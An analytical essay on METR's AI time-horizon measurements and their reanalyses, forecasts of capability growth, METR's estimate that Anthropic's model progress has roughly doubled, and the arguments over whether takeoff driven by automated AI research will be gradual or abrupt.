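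By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the seven-month trend would have put its horizon at 6.4 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one estimate was still consistent with the old rate. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would struggle with 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by then.

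METR's November doubling time fits Cotra's revised forecast better than the original. Ten more months at 3.6 months per doubling would raise the time horizon from 12 hours to about 80. Even the slow end of the interval gives about 50 hours, which is above Cotra's original 80th percentile. These extrapolations start from a noisy estimate, but progress in 2026 has been faster than the long-run trend.

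Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for tasks this long. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, whereas a month-long software project is usually a collection of smaller jobs. METR already does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most long projects can be divided this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since somebody still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it up. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

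### What the reanalyses found

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve *f* that all the models share:

$$\ln\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

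The number *α* represents the model's general ability on these tasks. The fitted curve rises in a nearly straight line over most of the range but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The new curve also gave better predictions on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out of the fitting.

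This affects the o3 calculation because about half of the doublings between GPT-4o's 9 minutes and o3's 94 lie below 30 minutes, where each doubling should have taken little gain in ability. But Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, almost exactly match their own estimates of general ability. METR fits its straight line to a model's results at every length, so one flat stretch distorts it little. o3's lead may therefore reflect a real gain in ability, even if minutes are a poor unit for measuring it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time on tasks longer than those in the current suite.

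METR also treats human times as exact, which is another weak point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) added the uncertainty in these times to the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

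The doubling time is more robust because it depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every human time is double the true value, every horizon is too, and the slope stays the same. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. For example, if METR's estimates were right for short tasks but double the true value for long ones, the newest models' horizons would appear to have doubled one more time than they really had. METR researcher Tom Cunningham has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the long tasks have no measured human times. ErnestScribbler could not test a related bias, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

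The trend is an uncertain guide to the years ahead. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports four reasonable models that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that speeds up towards infinity. But the METR researcher who wrote about the measure's limits sees a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything humans can would have no limit on its time horizon. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumptions about the shape of this growth moves the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

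### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified, and gradable by a program. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

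However, models did not improve more slowly on the messier tasks. On tasks under an hour, their success rate rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is METR's best answer to the objection that its tasks are artificial, because it suggests that models have shorter time horizons on real work but that those horizons double at a similar rate. The evidence is limited, though, because the suite contained nothing as messy as ordinary research.

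METR's November 2026 update included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, and is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

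AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. By his comparison, METR's trend implies horizons at 80% success that are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimates that the trend implies 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.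 He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The long horizons in Naam's comparison are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not measured by METR. The ECI is Epoch AI's single scale of model ability, which combines many benchmarks. Comparisons at the 80% level are also weak, because METR's curve has too few parameters to fit that level separately from the 50% level, and because in real work some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible as given, no agent could reach 80% at any length.

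How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the code. When METR tried its method on problems from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's horizons are based on the time taken by people who, like the contractors, are new to the code, and it compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who already know the code, this difference alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap.

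Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks points to faster growth. It rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which raised the odds of success from about 0.30 to 0.85. In METR's formula with *β* at 1, the horizon grows in proportion to the odds, so it would have doubled about every 4.6 months, close to METR's rate since 2023. This estimate is rough, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Both results could be right if agents are quickly getting better at long tasks but still fail too many short ones. In that case, people will have to keep checking agents' work for longer than the 50% trend suggests.

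## Whether reasoning models broke the trend, and what follows for takeoff

METR's data suggest that progress sped up around 2024, but the data points are too few and too noisy to show whether this was a one-time jump, a change to a faster trend, or both.

### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which scores the accuracy of code that models write to classify data. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

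Researchers tested each curve by fitting it to the data up to some date and measuring how far its predictions missed the results of the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the test. A curve that overfits past data does badly here.

The pair of lines predicted best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index taken together. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved two to three times as fast. On any single measure, though, several steadily accelerating curves predicted about as well, so we can't tell from these data how fast progress now is or whether it sped up only once. The pair of lines also benefits somewhat from hindsight, because Epoch AI knew in 2026 which models belonged on which line, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would have had only the old line.

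WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. The results cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break. WeirdML also gives models just five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI notes that developers have not focused on training for such conditions. The other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. WeirdML's answers are easy to check too, so the acceleration may depend on what developers train for as well as on whether a computer can check the answers.

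Epoch AI also can't tell what caused the break. The test dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, but developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and long chains of thought within the same few months.

### Predictions of a slowdown

If a new method caused the break, progress might slow once developers had used up its easy gains. In their February 2026 paper *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued that this was plausible. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that the curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed in June 2025.

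Such a curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The fitted curve ran close to o3's 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5's 137 minutes in August, so its ceiling was about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed that ceiling by January 2026, but the paper's data stopped at an earlier model. Pethokoukis (2026) reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take people about 16 hours.

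The curve fitted its own data well partly because the three researchers minimised errors in minutes rather than in logarithms. In minutes, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts nine million times as much as a 10% error on GPT-2's 2.4 seconds, so a few models from 2025 determined almost the whole shape of the curve.

Their main model is more interesting. It separates base ability from reasoning:

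$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr]$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *b* is the ability of the underlying language model and *r* is the quality of its reasoning. The constants *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set how much *b* and *r* contribute. Both *b* and *r* follow S-shaped curves, and because they multiply, reasoning can keep the time horizon growing after base ability flattens. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levelled off.

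Progress has not levelled off on that schedule. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. METR's tasks are too easy for the best models, so this result alone is not a clean test. But Anthropic's internal benchmark scores were also rising quickly in October, and OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks since March.

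Ge and the Bastanis said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish their own. They claimed more broadly that growth will stop unless a new breakthrough takes over from reasoning. This claim could still be right, but it is hard to refute because a defender can credit any continued growth to a new breakthrough.

Other forecasters expected a slowdown because of cost. Developers could increase reinforcement learning tenfold without adding much to the total bill while it used a small share of training computation, but another tenfold increase would cost far more once that share was large. These forecasters expected doubling times to return from about 3.5 months to seven in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster rate would leave horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, and that ratio would then stay constant, making the change a level shift spread over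 two years. METR's November interval excludes a return to seven months so far, but the forecast allows for the slowdown to come as late as 2027.

Greenblatt held a similar view in August 2025. He thought that year's faster progress was consistent with a one-time bump at o3 followed by growth nearer the historical rate, and he expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He also lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, from about 25% to 15%. His view fit the data he had, but METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is only about 110 days.

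### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One possible reason for faster progress in 2026 is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. METR staff examined this possibility inside Anthropic from August to October. They had access to internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

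The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

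Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment about the cause, which matters more for takeoff than the speedup itself. METR took no payment, and its conclusion went further than Anthropic's public statement in August, which described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". But Anthropic's researchers disagreed among themselves about how much of the speedup came from AI.

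The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. In public ECI scores, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speedup, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

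METR's own figures give this some support. When it included models from all developers, it found progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. But Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a reasoning mode, in February 2025, so the delay would have to be in scaling up the training rather than in adopting it. METR also saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speedup to AI. That is a reason to prefer METR's account, but not a strong one while its argument remains secret.

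Sources also disagree about the shape of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, its larger class of model, with no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches METR's data quite well. Epoch AI found the same combination of a jump and a steeper slope for reasoning models.

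| Estimate of the speedup | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, after a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

All of these are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. Whether it amounts to a doubling is much less certain.

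### What a doubling would imply about AI's contribution

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, though she did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, but METR thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

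Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speedup of researchers' work. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training computation. Finding those algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and in her simple model the two matter equally, so labour must rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Together, these steps give

$$\text{labour speedup} = \left(1 + \frac{g - 1}{s}\right)^2$$

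where *g* is the overall speedup and *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* gives 60% or 80% as possible values of *s*. At 60%, doubling overall progress requires researchers to work about seven times as fast. Cotra raises her own estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the result depends heavily on *g*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times. At the same value of *s*, that requires a labour speedup of about 4.7 times, while an overall speedup of 1.3 times requires only about 2.3.

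Even the lower figures would mean a large change in how research gets done. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues say that a 1.7-fold speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their own scenario of a rapid takeoff. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

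### Two arguments from benchmarks to takeoff

People can draw opposite conclusions about takeoff from this record. One argument starts with the jumps:

1. Reasoning models scored far above the trend on hard benchmarks.
2. Those scores came from a sudden rise in general ability.
3. A rise at least as large could happen when AI is near human level.
4. Takeoff is therefore likely to be abrupt.

The opposing argument starts with the smooth trend:

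1. Time horizons and the ECI have risen without very large jumps.
2. They track the abilities that will matter during takeoff.
3. The same pattern will continue once AI does most of the research.
4. Takeoff is therefore likely to be gradual.

The argument from jumps is weakest where it moves from benchmark scores to general ability. o3 was much further ahead of the trend on ARC-AGI than on METR's time horizon, and the break Epoch AI found on broader measures was also smaller. Reasoning models show that a new training method can change the rate of progress in a field that already spends billions. The claim that such a method could take AI from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks is much stronger.

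The argument from smoothness depends on whether the measures track the abilities that matter. METR found a doubling only on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training models. Staff described "signs of life" there. If choosing research directions is the last ability AI needs to work without humans, it could arrive late and suddenly while scores on coding tasks rise steadily. This is Yudkowsky's old worry about precursors, and a smooth trend in time horizons does little to answer it.

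Revenue is closer to real-world impact, but an industry's revenue growth can accelerate merely because a faster-growing company has become a larger part of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. However, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up.

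Hindsight is a problem for both arguments. ARC-AGI is designed to be hard for current models, which favours dramatic rises in scores. METR devised the time horizon in 2025 and then applied it to models going back to 2019. Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the vertical axis. METR's points form a nearly straight line when human time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale they stay near zero for years and then rise steeply. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence or of power over the world.

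Results from after METR published its measure are better evidence, since nobody could have chosen the measure to fit them. As the trend predicted, there has been nothing close to a ten-year jump since March 2025, but horizons have risen considerably faster than the predicted rate of one doubling every seven months.

### Would the pattern survive automated research?

Even a perfect measure of past progress might mislead about takeoff, because the process behind the trend is changing. Until recently, companies added researchers and computing power at fairly steady rates, which helped keep progress steady even as good ideas became harder to find. When AI does the research, each improvement in AI also adds research labour. The past trend provides almost no evidence about how strong that feedback is.

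In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the loop into steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort, which produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind less about the other links, so he now considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after AI has fully automated AI research, only moderately more likely than before.

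Sceptics argue that computing power will become the bottleneck. If half the time in every research project goes to running experiments, and AI can't shorten that half, then even infinitely fast researchers could only double the rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson argues that METR's result rules out strong versions of this view. Cotra's arithmetic supports that, since doubling overall progress would require algorithms to improve about two and a half to three times as fast, more than the twofold limit allows. But if the true overall speedup is 1.3, algorithms need to improve only about 1.5 times as fast, which is comfortably below that limit.

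A weaker bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson points out that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, and researchers could not find or use such algorithms without more training computation. METR foresaw no bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis as well.

The next year of data should be more informative than the last. If AI has given research a one-time boost, diminishing returns should slow progress towards the old rate. Even staying at twice the old rate would require AI's contribution to keep growing, because hiring more people only offsets diminishing returns at their old pace. If the rate climbs well past double while computing power grows no faster than before, the feedback loop is probably strengthening.
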